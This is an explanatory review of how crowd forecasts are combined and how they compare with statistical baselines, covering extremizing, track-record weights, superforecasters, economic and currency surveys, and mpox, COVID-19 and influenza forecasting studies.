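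Pushing a forecast away from 0.5 can even move it in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) measure extremity from the base rate. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a forecast of 30% already reflects evidence of rain. If several forecasters reach 30% from separate evidence, the combined forecast should usually be higher, but the formula with a = 2 lowers it to 16%. They also show that the more information forecasters share, the less reason there is to extremize, and that sometimes the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average.

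The same idea works for quantities. The thesis gives an example in which GDP growth has averaged 3% and three forecasts are 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their mean, 1.3%, is 1.7 points below the historical average. Multiplying that gap by 1.5 gives a forecast of 0.5%. If members of a crowd each stay too close to a familiar number, such as the last observed value, their average will too, and this correction can partly offset that bias.

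### Weights for recency and track record

Most systems give newer forecasts more weight. Ungar and colleagues let the weight of each forecast decay over a couple of days. Atanasov and colleagues kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams, but 73% of those from superforecasters when averaging probabilities.

They also gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. Such weights are useful only if accurate forecasters stay accurate. Among ordinary forecasters who returned the next season, rankings in the two seasons had a correlation of 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's rank.

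A new crowd has no track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied this problem in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the same US intelligence research agency started in 2017. The competition assigned forecasters to research teams at random, so no team could recruit proven ones. Intelligence tests helped predict accuracy at first, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in.

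The benefit of such weights varies. Metaculus built a version of its forecast that gave more weight to users with good records and extremized the result. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that this version had a Brier score of 0.122, about 4% better than the ordinary community prediction's 0.127.

### Combining whole distributions

Forecasts given as distributions can be combined by averaging either their densities or their quantiles. Suppose two people each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, one centered on 100 and the other on 140.

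Averaging the two densities means adding the curves and halving the result, which gives a curve with two humps. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of their centers, here 100 + 400 = 500, so the standard deviation is about 22. The 80% range runs from 92 to 148.

Averaging the quantiles means taking the mean of the two 10th percentiles, the mean of the two 90th percentiles and so on. The result here is a single bell curve centered on 120, with a standard deviation of 10 and an 80% range of 107 to 133. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance.

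Averaging densities treats disagreement as uncertainty. That is right if the two people disagree because one of them misunderstands the situation, since the outcome will then probably be near 100 or near 140. If they see the situation the same way and their centers differ only by chance, the disagreement doesn't justify the extra width, though the width may still help because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averages in 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, he rejected at the 5% level the hypothesis that the averages were statistically accurate, when chance alone would produce two or three rejections.

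Crowd forecasts can also have ranges that are too wide, as in the mpox study. Taylor and Meng describe trimming, which leaves out some of the individual forecasts, as a way to control the width of an averaged density.

### Polls, markets and superforecasters

In the first year of the Good Judgment Project, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, trade in a market, or discuss questions in online teams of 15 to 20. Teams and markets both beat the average of people working alone. The simple average of the teams' forecasts was less accurate than the market, but became more accurate once the researchers added weights, discounted old forecasts and moved probabilities closer to 0 or 1 (extremizing).

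*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found the same pattern with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. The market beat the simple mean of the polls, but the adjusted team polls beat the market, especially early in long-running questions. Those markets matched buyers with sellers. That design did worse than an automated market maker in Atanasov and colleagues' randomized comparison (Brier scores of 0.245 and 0.211), so part of the polls' advantage came from being compared with a weaker type of market.

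The final season used the better market design. The table gives Brier scores on its 136 questions, on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Crowd | Simple average of team polls | Adjusted team polls | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (430 in polls, 404 in the market) | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters (139 in polls, 122 in the market) | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.173 |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters cut the score of the simple average by 27%, while all the adjustments to ordinary forecasters' polls combined cut it by 11%. The gap between polls and markets was not statistically significant. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices with a = 1.32 lowered their score to 0.161, almost the same as the polls' score.

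Superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters came from distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, as they were no better calibrated. Some of this advantage may reflect experience as well as talent, since 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season.

Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the simple average with only two of the ten superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people. The score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176, still much better than the ordinary crowd's. Having five times as many superforecasters therefore improved the score by only 6%, as one would expect if their errors were substantially correlated.

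A market price does not reflect everything its traders know. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people trade on geopolitical events and state their probabilities directly. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

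## What forecasters know that the data series does not: economic and currency forecasts

Averaging removes the noise of individual forecasters, but a crowd can't beat a random walk unless somebody in it knows something about the coming shock. Economists often do, because official figures come out weeks after the period they describe, and in the meantime economists can follow fuel prices, layoffs, bond yields and news of strikes.

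### How early knowledge of a shock fades

Suppose a series follows a random walk whose shocks have variance σ². At horizon h, the no-change forecast has an average squared error of hσ². Now suppose forecasters can already account for a share s of the variance of the next shock but know nothing about the shocks after it. Their average squared error is (h − s)σ², and dividing by the baseline's gives the relative score:

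(h − s)/h = 1 − s/h

With s = 0.5, the relative score is 0.50 one step ahead, 0.88 four steps ahead and 0.94 eight steps ahead. The forecaster's knowledge removes the same 0.5σ² from the squared error at every horizon, but each extra period adds another σ² that nobody can foresee. For root-mean-square errors, the ratios are the square roots of these, 0.71, 0.94 and 0.97, and the 3% lead at eight steps is too small to detect in most samples.

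If the series returns to its mean, the lead fades faster, because the shock itself fades. When forecasters compete with a correct autoregression, their relative score is

1 − s · φ^(2(h−1)) · (1 − φ²) / (1 − φ^(2h))

With φ = 0.8 and s = 0.5, this gives 0.94 after four periods and 0.99 after eight. If φ = 0, the lead disappears after one period.

Crowds also add their own errors. If the crowd's forecast of a random walk includes independent noise with variance nσ², the relative score becomes (h − s + n)/h, so the crowd loses at every horizon if n is larger than s.

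These formulas assume that forecasters know nothing about later shocks. When forecasters do know something about them, as in some outbreaks, the crowd's lead can grow with the horizon instead.

### Professional forecasters against autoregressive models

In *Characterising how surveys of US macrovariables add value*, Clements (2012) compared the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an autoregression, using surveys from 1981 onward. He refitted the autoregression each quarter to the data available to panelists at the time. The table gives the survey's average squared error divided by the autoregression's. The current quarter counts as one step ahead because the last published figure is for the quarter before.

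| Series | Current quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | 4 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Formula with s = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

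The order of the rows for the current quarter matches how much of the quarter the panelists have already seen when they reply, midway through it. By then they know the first month's bill rate and unemployment rate, and they can follow the bill rate daily. They usually don't have the first month's consumer prices, and there is no official GDP figure for any part of the quarter.

For inflation, the current-quarter figure implies s = 0.59. The formula predicts a relative score of 0.71 one quarter later, almost exactly what Clements found. After that, the survey's lead shrinks faster than the formula predicts, which is what we would expect if many shocks to inflation are temporary. For unemployment, the lead lasts longer than predicted. An s of 0.78 implies a relative score of 0.84 four quarters later, but the actual score was 0.66. Unemployment tends to rise for several quarters in a row during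 a recession, so early signs of one shock also help predict the next ones.

Some of that lead comes from the monthly figures that panelists have already seen. In Stark's data from 1985 to 2007, the survey's root-mean-square error for current-quarter unemployment was 0.60 times that of an ordinary autoregression and 0.85 times that of one that also used those figures. For forecasts four quarters further ahead, the second ratio was 0.79, so the panelists knew something about unemployment that its past values did not contain.

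The choice of baseline matters as much as the data. Against first-release GDP figures, the survey's error four quarters ahead was 0.74 times the no-change forecast's but 0.98 times the autoregression's. Quarterly growth varies so much that last quarter's rate is a poor predictor of growth a year later, and a forecaster can beat the no-change forecast just by predicting average growth.

The ten-year Treasury bond rate is a harder test, because its current value already reflects what traders expect. In Stark's data, the ratio of the survey's root-mean-square error to that of a no-change forecast was 0.42 for the current quarter, then 0.88, 0.97, 1.00 and 1.02 for the next four. The first ratio implies s = 0.83, and the formula then gives a ratio of 0.91 four quarters later. Panelists could have kept that lead by repeating the latest bond rate, but they didn't, so their views about where rates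 would go next probably added more noise than information. However, the sample has only 60 quarters, and in Stark's tests the last three ratios did not differ significantly from 1.

Data revisions make GDP comparisons less certain. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a review, notes that revisions seriously complicate both making and judging GDP forecasts, but affect inflation forecasts much less. In Stark's data, the survey's current-quarter error for GDP growth was 0.81 times the autoregression's when he scored both against the first release, and 0.91 times when he scored them against the figures available in 2010. Panelists are better at anticipating the first estimate than the later, more complete ones.

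### Giving the model the same starting point

If forecasters are more accurate because they know the present better, a simple model that starts from their nowcast should be about as accurate as they are. Faust and Wright, in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, tested this with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared before each policy meeting. The Greenbook comes from one institution, not a crowd, but it relies on judgment and an enormous amount of information. The staff reproduce much of the calculation behind the official GDP figure, so they can estimate it before its release. They also allow for temporary disruptions such as dock strikes and hurricanes.

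Faust and Wright collected 145 Greenbooks from 1980 to 2000, along with the data available on each Greenbook's date. The published data typically ended one or two quarters before that date, so they filled the gap with the Fed staff's estimates. They then forecast from there with ten time-series methods, including a random walk, autoregressions and models with dozens of economic predictors. Finally, they repeated the exercise from later starting points by adding the staff's forecasts for up to three quarters ahead to the data.

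For GDP growth, the staff's lead disappeared once the models had the current-quarter estimate. None of the methods clearly beat a plain autoregression on the last four quarters. Using data on interest rates, unemployment and prices was no better than assuming growth would return to its average at the usual speed.

For inflation, by contrast, even when the models started from the staff's forecast for three quarters ahead, the staff were generally more accurate about the quarters after that. A better nowcast can't explain this, since the models had the same one.

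### Where inflation is heading

An autoregression pulls its forecasts toward the average of the data it was fitted to, which can be out of date. Between 1981 and 2008, the survey's forecast of inflation a year ahead fell from about 8% to about 2%. The autoregression's forecast in Clements changed little on average, because its data still included high inflation from earlier decades. The panelists could see that the economy had changed and lower their long-run expectations.

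Much of the crowd's advantage seems to come from these two pieces of information, the present rate and the long-run rate. Faust and Wright (2013) found in *Forecasting Inflation* that survey forecasts beat models, often by a wide margin. But a simple forecast, which draws a smooth path from the survey's estimate for the current quarter to its long-run forecast, came close to matching the surveys and did about as well as the models or better. If the current-quarter estimate is 4% and the long-run forecast is 2%, for example, an even path over four quarters would be 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% and 2%. The panelists' separate forecasts for the quarters in between therefore added little.

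Panelists sometimes expect inflation to go past its long-run rate before settling there. In the last quarter of 2008, the latest published inflation rate was close to 7% and the survey's year-ahead forecast was about 2%, but panelists expected a rate below −3% for the current quarter. Clements tested whether such forecasts are useful by replacing them with ones that didn't go past the long-run rate. This increased the squared error by 57% for current-quarter inflation and 10% for the next quarter, but made the forecasts for the two quarters after that very slightly better. Panelists' knowledge of specific events therefore helped for about six months.

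The most extensive comparison of inflation forecasts, *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007), tested 39 methods on US inflation over the coming year. Its baseline was an autoregression with an added term for the latest forecast error. The table shows root-mean-square errors for consumer price inflation, divided by the baseline's.

| Method | 1985–2002 | 1995–2002 |
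|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Livingston survey (economists) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Michigan survey (households) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| No change from the past year's inflation | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Model that switches between inflation regimes | 1.25 | 0.76 |

The surveys had no timing advantage in this test, since the models used data through the end of each quarter, some of it later revised. The surveys also beat the models by more over the coming year than Clements found for a single quarter a year away, partly because the coming year includes the near quarters, where surveys do best.

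Households did surprisingly well for people with no obvious access to inside knowledge. They forecast worse than both groups of professionals in the longer sample, but in the shorter one they matched the Survey of Professional Forecasters, although the Livingston economists did better. Ang and colleagues considered whether households simply repeat last year's inflation rate, but the households were more accurate than that rule. Their performance suggests that much of the surveys' advantage comes from a reasonable sense of the prevailing inflation rate, which doesn't require much economics.

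The surveys' success also depended on whether they asked about the quantity being forecast. The professional survey's panelists forecast consumer prices. When their forecasts were applied to a different price index, which the Federal Reserve uses in much of its policy work, the error was 20% larger than the baseline's in the longer sample and 25% larger in the shorter one. The best method for that index was to repeat the past year's rate. The shorter sample covers only about seven separate years, and the surveys' lead in it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the models' parameters.

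The size of the advantage also varies by period. Earlier research found that the Federal Reserve forecast inflation and output better than commercial forecasters from 1970 to 1991. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 this lead held only for inflation at very short horizons. Both the Fed and the commercial forecasters also lost much of their advantage over naive baselines. The 1990s were unusually calm, and recognizing big shocks early helps forecasters little when there are few of them. Results from Europe fit this explanation. Profumo tested the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters against simple baselines and found that the baselines did better in some cases, but the tests favored the survey more often after the 2008 financial crisis.

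### Counting wins across 20 indicators

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) compares forecasters with ARIMA on every question in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. ARIMA predicts a series from its past values, and can also model the changes in the series and use its own recent errors. Across 13,893 comparisons on 20 indicators, the model beat the crowd in 28% and a randomly chosen panelist in 35%.

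The model's average error was 31% of the true value, compared with 22% for a typical economist on the panel and 19% for the crowd. A typical economist therefore achieved three quarters of the crowd's improvement over the model. In this survey, individual forecasters' knowledge contributed more to that improvement than combining their forecasts did.

The comparison favors the crowd. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari fitted the model to only 12 quarters of data, while Stark used 60 for his autoregressions. They also scored the crowd by whichever of the mean and median was closer to the outcome, though they report that this hardly mattered. The average errors depend heavily on inflation and growth rates near zero, where small misses become large percentage errors. If inflation is 0.1% and the forecast is 0.3%, the error is 200%. The win rate doesn't have that problem, but it combines all five horizons,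 so it doesn't show how quickly the crowd's lead fades. The contests also aren't independent, since the same recession affects many indicators and up to five surveys of each one.

### Exchange rates

The baseline for exchange rates usually already includes a forecaster's information, because traders have acted on it. An outsider reading the same news has an s close to zero, and any noise in their forecast makes it worse than the baseline.

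*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested how well economic models forecast the dollar's value against other major currencies one to twelve months ahead. None did better than a random walk, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of their inputs, such as interest rates and money supplies. Knowing next year's economic data would therefore not have been enough to forecast the currencies. According to Lehmann, researchers have since had modest successes, but no statistical model has beaten the random walk consistently.

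Lehmann's study tested whether an online crowd could do better. Eleven of its 13 Metaculus questions asked whether a currency would lose more than 15% against the dollar in 2022, and the other two asked whether the pound would fall to one dollar. The study used the Metaculus crowd forecast that weights forecasters by track record. In the main series of questions, 61 amateurs made 2,453 predictions for a share of a prize pool, and the average payout was under $10.

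To get each day's random-walk probability, Lehmann measured the size of the currency's daily movements so far, simulated 10,000 paths to the end of the year, and calculated the share that crossed the threshold. The random walk's average Brier score was 0.042, and the crowd's was 72% higher, at 0.073. Both were far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but only one of the 13 events happened, a fall in the Russian ruble, so anyone who gave low probabilities would have scored well on most questions.

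The crowd's main mistake was to overestimate the chance of a crash. When the crowd gave a probability of 20%, the random walk gave about 16% on average. The crowd's forecasts also responded too little to movements in the exchange rate.

Such forecasts can become too high simply because time passes. Suppose a currency is 8% above the threshold and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.6%. A random walk that reaches a threshold is equally likely to finish on either side of it, so the chance of reaching it is twice the chance of finishing beyond it. With 100 trading days left, the chance of reaching it is about 18%. If the rate is unchanged with 25 days left, that chance is below 1%. If the currency never reaches the threshold, a forecaster who entered 18% and never updated it would still add a squared error of 0.03 a day over those last 25 days, while the recalculated random walk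 would add almost nothing.

Any of the 61 forecasters could have run the same simulation, so Lehmann's result is better evidence of how amateurs with very little money at stake handle rare events than of what people could achieve. Earlier studies he reviews differ on whether professionals forecast exchange rates better than amateurs.

Market prices are not always the best available forecast. Lehmann cites a comparison by Karvetski (2023), *Superforecasting the Fed's Target Range*, in which crowd forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate were more accurate than CME FedWatch. That tool converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities, so some of its error may come from the conversion rather than the traders. Interest-rate decisions also differ from exchange rates because a small committee makes them on announced dates and explains its thinking in public, which gives careful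 readers more information than a currency's daily movements do.

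## Forecasting an outbreak one to eight weeks ahead

Infections take days or weeks to appear in official case counts, whereas news about a currency usually reaches its price within minutes. This week's infections also cause next week's. Someone who correctly judges how fast a disease is spreading could therefore beat a simple model at forecasting cases several weeks ahead.

### Mpox, May to July 2022

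Mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox, began spreading in May 2022 through countries that had rarely seen it. Within two weeks of the first reported case in London, McAndrew and colleagues posted their six questions on Metaculus. Three asked for the total number of cases on July 1 in Europe, the United States and Canada respectively. Two others asked how many US states would have a case on July 1 and how many countries would have one by July 31. The sixth asked whether the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare an international public health emergency before 2023.

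The first forecasts were mostly too low. *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, covers the 686 forecasts made between May 19 and 24. The table compares some of those probabilities with the outcomes and with the Metaculus medians when the questions closed, for Europe, the United States, Canada, US states and countries.

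| Question | Crowd's forecast in late May | Closing median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in Europe | 23% chance of 2,000 or more | 4,419 | 4,867 |
| Cases in the United States | 40% chance of 100 or more | 376 | 395 |
| Cases in Canada | 48% chance of 100 or more | 310 | 294 |
| US states with a case | 33% chance of 20 or more | 28 | 29 |
| Countries with a case | 84% chance of 30 or more | 80 | 79 |

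The closing medians were all within 10% of the outcome. This is weak evidence of skill, because by then forecasters already had almost all the information that determined the outcome. The European question, for example, closed one day before its outcome.

Early news sometimes moved the crowd's forecasts in the wrong direction. In the first few days, its median forecast for the number of affected US states fell from 35 to 14, and its probability of a WHO emergency fell from above 80% to about 25%. That probability was still 40% a week before the WHO declared the emergency on July 23. A 40% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

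McAndrew and colleagues averaged the forecasters' distributions with equal weights and calculated the weighted interval score at each horizon. They left out the WHO question because none of the three models could produce a probability for it. From two to eight weeks ahead, the crowd had lower absolute errors and lower weighted interval scores than the random walk, the autoregressive model and the doubling-time model. One week ahead, it beat the autoregressive and doubling-time models but lost to the random walk.

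That summary is for the typical question, and individual questions varied. For the number of countries, the crowd scored 10 against the random walk's 13 five weeks ahead. Two weeks ahead, it scored 8 against 6, so the random walk was also better at two weeks. In the two forecasts of Canadian cases that the study plots, the crowd scored 60 against 98 and 105 against 212.

McAndrew and colleagues also fitted a line to the relative scores. On the scale they used, 0 means a tie with the random walk and negative values favor the crowd. The line starts at 0.42 and falls by 0.16 for each extra week of horizon. It is another 0.21 lower for the three questions on case totals, which people answered on a logarithmic axis. If these values are natural logarithms, which fits the plotted examples, the line gives the following relative scores:

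| Horizon | Countries and US states | Case totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| 2 weeks | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 weeks | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 5 weeks | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 8 weeks | 0.42 | no question ran this long |

The crowd's relative score improved by about 15% with each extra week, and the 95% confidence interval for that slope excludes zero. On the fitted line, the crowd overtook the random walk after about nine days for case totals and after two and a half weeks for countries and states, but these crossover points are less certain than the slope.

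### Why the forecasts were low

Most individual forecasters had a median below the outcome for all five totals at nearly every horizon. The main exception was Canada, where forecasts rose above the outcome in the last two days.

One explanation is anchoring, starting from a familiar number and adjusting too little. McAndrew and colleagues compared each person's most likely value with the latest published count. The rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.76 for case totals one to three weeks ahead, and between 0.34 and 0.43 for those four to six weeks ahead.

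These correlations would be positive even without anchoring, because the latest count rises every week and people would raise their forecasts on bad news anyway. The low forecasts make anchoring plausible, since people who start from the latest count and add too little will forecast below the outcome.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, according to earlier research that McAndrew and colleagues cite. US monkeypox counts show how large the effect can be. Asterisk's *Modeling the End of Monkeypox*, a forecaster's account in a magazine, gives 32 confirmed cases on June 3, 563 on July 3 and 6,599 on August 3. (This is apparently a different tally from the one that settled the Metaculus question.) Someone who expected on July 3 that the next month would add 531 cases, as the previous one had, would have forecast about 1,100, a sixth of the actual total. Someone who expected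 the total to multiply by the same factor again would have forecast about 9,900, 50% more than the actual total.

Low forecasts in May 2022 may still have been reasonable. The history of mpox gave forecasters good reason to expect the outbreak to die out, but it spread through new routes and became several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier one. McAndrew and colleagues point out that experts also underestimated COVID-19 in 2020. However, researchers mostly study forecasts of outbreaks that became large, and those are the ones where past experience makes people guess too low.

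### How a logarithmic axis helped the crowd

Metaculus staff decided which questions had a logarithmic axis, on which the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Forecasters drew a bell-shaped curve on that axis. A symmetric curve on a logarithmic axis has a long upper tail when converted to case counts.

Suppose a forecaster's median is 100 cases and the 80% range is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, running from a third of the median to three times the median, or 33 to 300. A range with the same median and lower end that is symmetric on an ordinary axis would run from 33 to 167. If the outcome is 294, the weighted interval score from the median and this one range is 82 for the logarithmic forecast and 158 for the ordinary one. The median was far too low in both forecasts, but the longer upper tail of the logarithmic one roughly halved the penalty.

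McAndrew and colleagues think that this happened in the mpox study and that some forecasters may not have intended such long tails. They could not test this because nobody answered the same question on both axes. The three questions with a logarithmic axis were also the three about cases. Case totals outgrow a no-change forecast faster than the number of affected US states, which cannot exceed 50. The estimated benefit of the logarithmic axis is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.48, so the true benefit could be zero.

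A long upper tail is also a reasonable shape for an epidemic forecast. If the growth rate is uncertain, that uncertainty compounds over time, so the range should extend further above the central estimate than below it. The axis may therefore have helped people express their uncertainty correctly.

The crowd's ranges barely narrowed as July 1 approached, and they included totals that were already impossible. A week before the outcome, Canada already had 260 cases, but the crowd's 10th percentile was 38. One forecaster complained that about 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers. Metaculus gave people no way to assign zero probability to a range. Weighting all forecasts equally probably made the ranges worse, because a forecast of 60 cases made in May counted as much in late June as a new one.

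### Whether the models were a fair test

McAndrew and colleagues say their three models are not a rigorous attempt to predict the outbreak. The random walk had no drift, so it was bound to fall behind any growing total. The Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemiological Update on Monkeypox* (2022) reports that cases worldwide rose by 41.6% in the week to July 7. At that rate the total would double every two weeks, and a no-change forecast would be 29% too low after one week and 82% too low after five.

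The random walk's range was also much too narrow. McAndrew and colleagues fitted it with a prior, a starting assumption that the data then adjust, under which the variance of the weekly steps averages 1, which suits a series that moves by about one case a week. If a total has risen by 50 in each of the past five weeks, fitting with this prior gives a most probable variance of about 78, or typical weekly steps of about 9 cases. The model's 80% range two weeks ahead then extends only 16 cases either side of the last value, while the total is on course to rise by 100. The weighted interval score penalizes such a range heavily.

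The autoregressive and doubling-time models could follow growth, so beating them means more. But five weeks before July 1, the outbreak was only a few weeks old. Because the models used weekly totals, they had only two or three data points, too few to estimate a growth rate precisely.

A better growth model would not necessarily have beaten the crowd. *Performance analysis of mathematical methods used to forecast the 2022 New York City mpox outbreak* found that the average error of exponential models two weeks ahead rose from 53 cases a week in the first half of July to 457 in the second half. A model that includes the shrinking number of people still at risk did well later, once the slowdown made it possible to estimate that number, but nobody knew enough to set it up early on. However, *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks and other time series models*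 (Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that models which add up several overlapping waves were over 10% more accurate than a standard ARIMA model on the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic, though nobody has compared those models with the crowd.

The crowd also had lower absolute errors from two weeks ahead onward. Absolute error ignores the width of the forecast range, so neither the long tails nor the models' narrow ranges can explain this advantage. With only a few weekly totals to go on, people's estimates of a new outbreak's speed were more accurate than those from growth curves fitted to the same totals. The study does not show that a crowd beats a good epidemic model. Even the advantage over growth curves could depend on the course of this outbreak, since the comparison uses five related totals from it alone.

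### COVID-19 in Germany and Poland

Two studies of COVID-19 compared crowd forecasts with much stronger baselines. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts each week from October 2020 to March 2021, predicting weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. Their baseline combined the forecasts of the other teams that submitted models to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, five teams on average.

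The typical crowd forecast combined only six people. Most of the 32 participants forecast once and dropped out, and the only two who took part every week helped write the study.

The team also built two models. The renewal model estimates how many people each infected person infects and holds that number constant, which roughly continues the latest exponential trend. The convolution model predicts deaths as a fraction of earlier cases. The table gives the relative scores for forecasts two weeks ahead.

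| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd had the best score for cases at every horizon. Germany began a partial lockdown on November 2, 2020, and on November 11 it limited who could get a test. Every method missed the November peak and forecast too many cases afterward, but the crowd adapted fastest and the combined models slowest. Forecasters in the crowd may have known about the lockdown and the testing rules, while a model that relies on past cases can't adjust until reported cases fall.

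The crowd's ranges were far too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 50% ranges contained 36% of outcomes and its 90% ranges contained 55%. Four weeks ahead, the figures were 5% and 38%. The mpox crowd's ranges were too wide, and part of the difference comes from how the studies combined forecasts. The German and Polish study averaged people's quantiles, while the mpox study averaged their distributions, which gives wider ranges. People in the German and Polish study also chose narrower ranges than the app's default forecast, which repeated the last observed value and based its width on recent weekly changes.

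### Why deaths suited the models

People who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive some weeks earlier, so recent cases already contain much of the information about deaths in the next few weeks. Suppose that 2% of reported cases die, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after. If the last three weekly case counts were 10,000, 14,000 and 20,000, the formula gives

deaths next week = 0.02 × (0.5 × 14,000 + 0.5 × 10,000) = 240

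deaths in two weeks = 0.02 × (0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 14,000) = 340

Both forecasts use only cases that have already happened. Deaths in three weeks depend partly on next week's cases, so forecasting those deaths requires forecasting cases first.

The results match this pattern. On deaths, the convolution model beat the crowd at shorter horizons but lost to it three and four weeks ahead. The renewal model, which used past deaths and ignored cases, did worst at every horizon. The crowd can see the case numbers too, but it is hard to work out the delay between cases and deaths in one's head. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Chimeric forecasting*, a US study of COVID-19, found the same split between cases and deaths.

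The formula needs a stable death rate. If vaccination halves the rate to 1%, the forecast of 340 deaths becomes twice the actual number.

### A second test in the United Kingdom

The UK study ran for 13 weeks, from May to August 2021, when vaccination was well under way. Prizes and publicity attracted 90 participants, with a median of 17 per week, though most still forecast only once.

Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly. They could also forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and let a model convert it into cases and deaths. The baseline was the European Forecast Hub's combined forecast. Bosse and colleagues scored each forecast twice, once in numbers of people and once after taking logarithms, which measures proportional errors. These are the relative scores two weeks ahead.

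| Crowd forecast | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

For cases, the winner depends on the scale. When forecasts are scored in numbers of people, the weeks around the July peak dominate the average, and the Hub's lower forecasts did less badly just after the peak. On the log scale, the weeks in June and July when everyone underestimated the rise count for more. But four weeks ahead, the Hub won on both scales.

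The pattern from Germany and Poland did not repeat. Direct forecasts of deaths were better than the Hub's, while direct forecasts of cases were slightly worse. The results for deaths in the second row of the table may have been poor because the model behind them used the last four weeks of data to estimate the share of cases that die, then held it constant. That summer the share was changing quickly because of vaccination, a new variant and a wave of infections among younger people. Cases peaked in July, but deaths kept rising slowly. Participants could not see the death forecasts that their reproduction numbers implied, so they could not correct them.

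This fits the idea that models do better on deaths only while the link between cases and deaths is stable, but the evidence is limited. The study covers 13 forecast dates in one country, and most of the gaps between the crowd and the Hub are small compared with the week-to-week variation. Deaths also rose steadily, which made them easy to predict. The Hub's forecast included the crowd's submission, which pulls the relative scores toward 1.

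In both studies, people and models tended to forecast too few cases while numbers were rising and too many after the peak. The mpox questions came due while the outbreak was still growing fast, so the same slow adjustment would have made those forecasts too low. People therefore seem to lag behind a changing trend rather than favor low numbers.

### Influenza and chikungunya

Seasonal influenza has a long record of similar epidemics, which mpox and COVID-19 lacked. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (2017), Farrow, Brooks and colleagues showed volunteers a chart of the current US season beside past ones and asked them to draw the rest of the curve. The curve was the percentage of patients with flu-like symptoms, nationally and in each of ten regions. The crowd forecast was the median of the volunteers' predictions. An average of 16 of the 48 volunteers took part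 each week in the 2014–2015 season, and 12 of 23 in the next.

Farrow and colleagues compared the crowd with two statistical systems each season, all of them serious entries in a forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One to four weeks ahead, the crowd was closer to the outcome than each system more than half the time. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four systems, but the tests overstate the certainty because they treat neighboring weeks as independent. The crowd's forecasts were within 10% of the outcome almost half the time one week ahead and about a quarter of the time four weeks ahead.

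The statistical systems gave better probabilities than the volunteers for the height and timing of the season's peak. This may be because the systems built their forecasts from the full range of past seasons, which is a good guide to how high and how late a peak can be. It may also be because each volunteer gave only a single curve, so Farrow and colleagues had to measure uncertainty by how much the volunteers disagreed. If every volunteer draws the same curve because it seems most likely, the combined forecast looks certain even though each of them is unsure.

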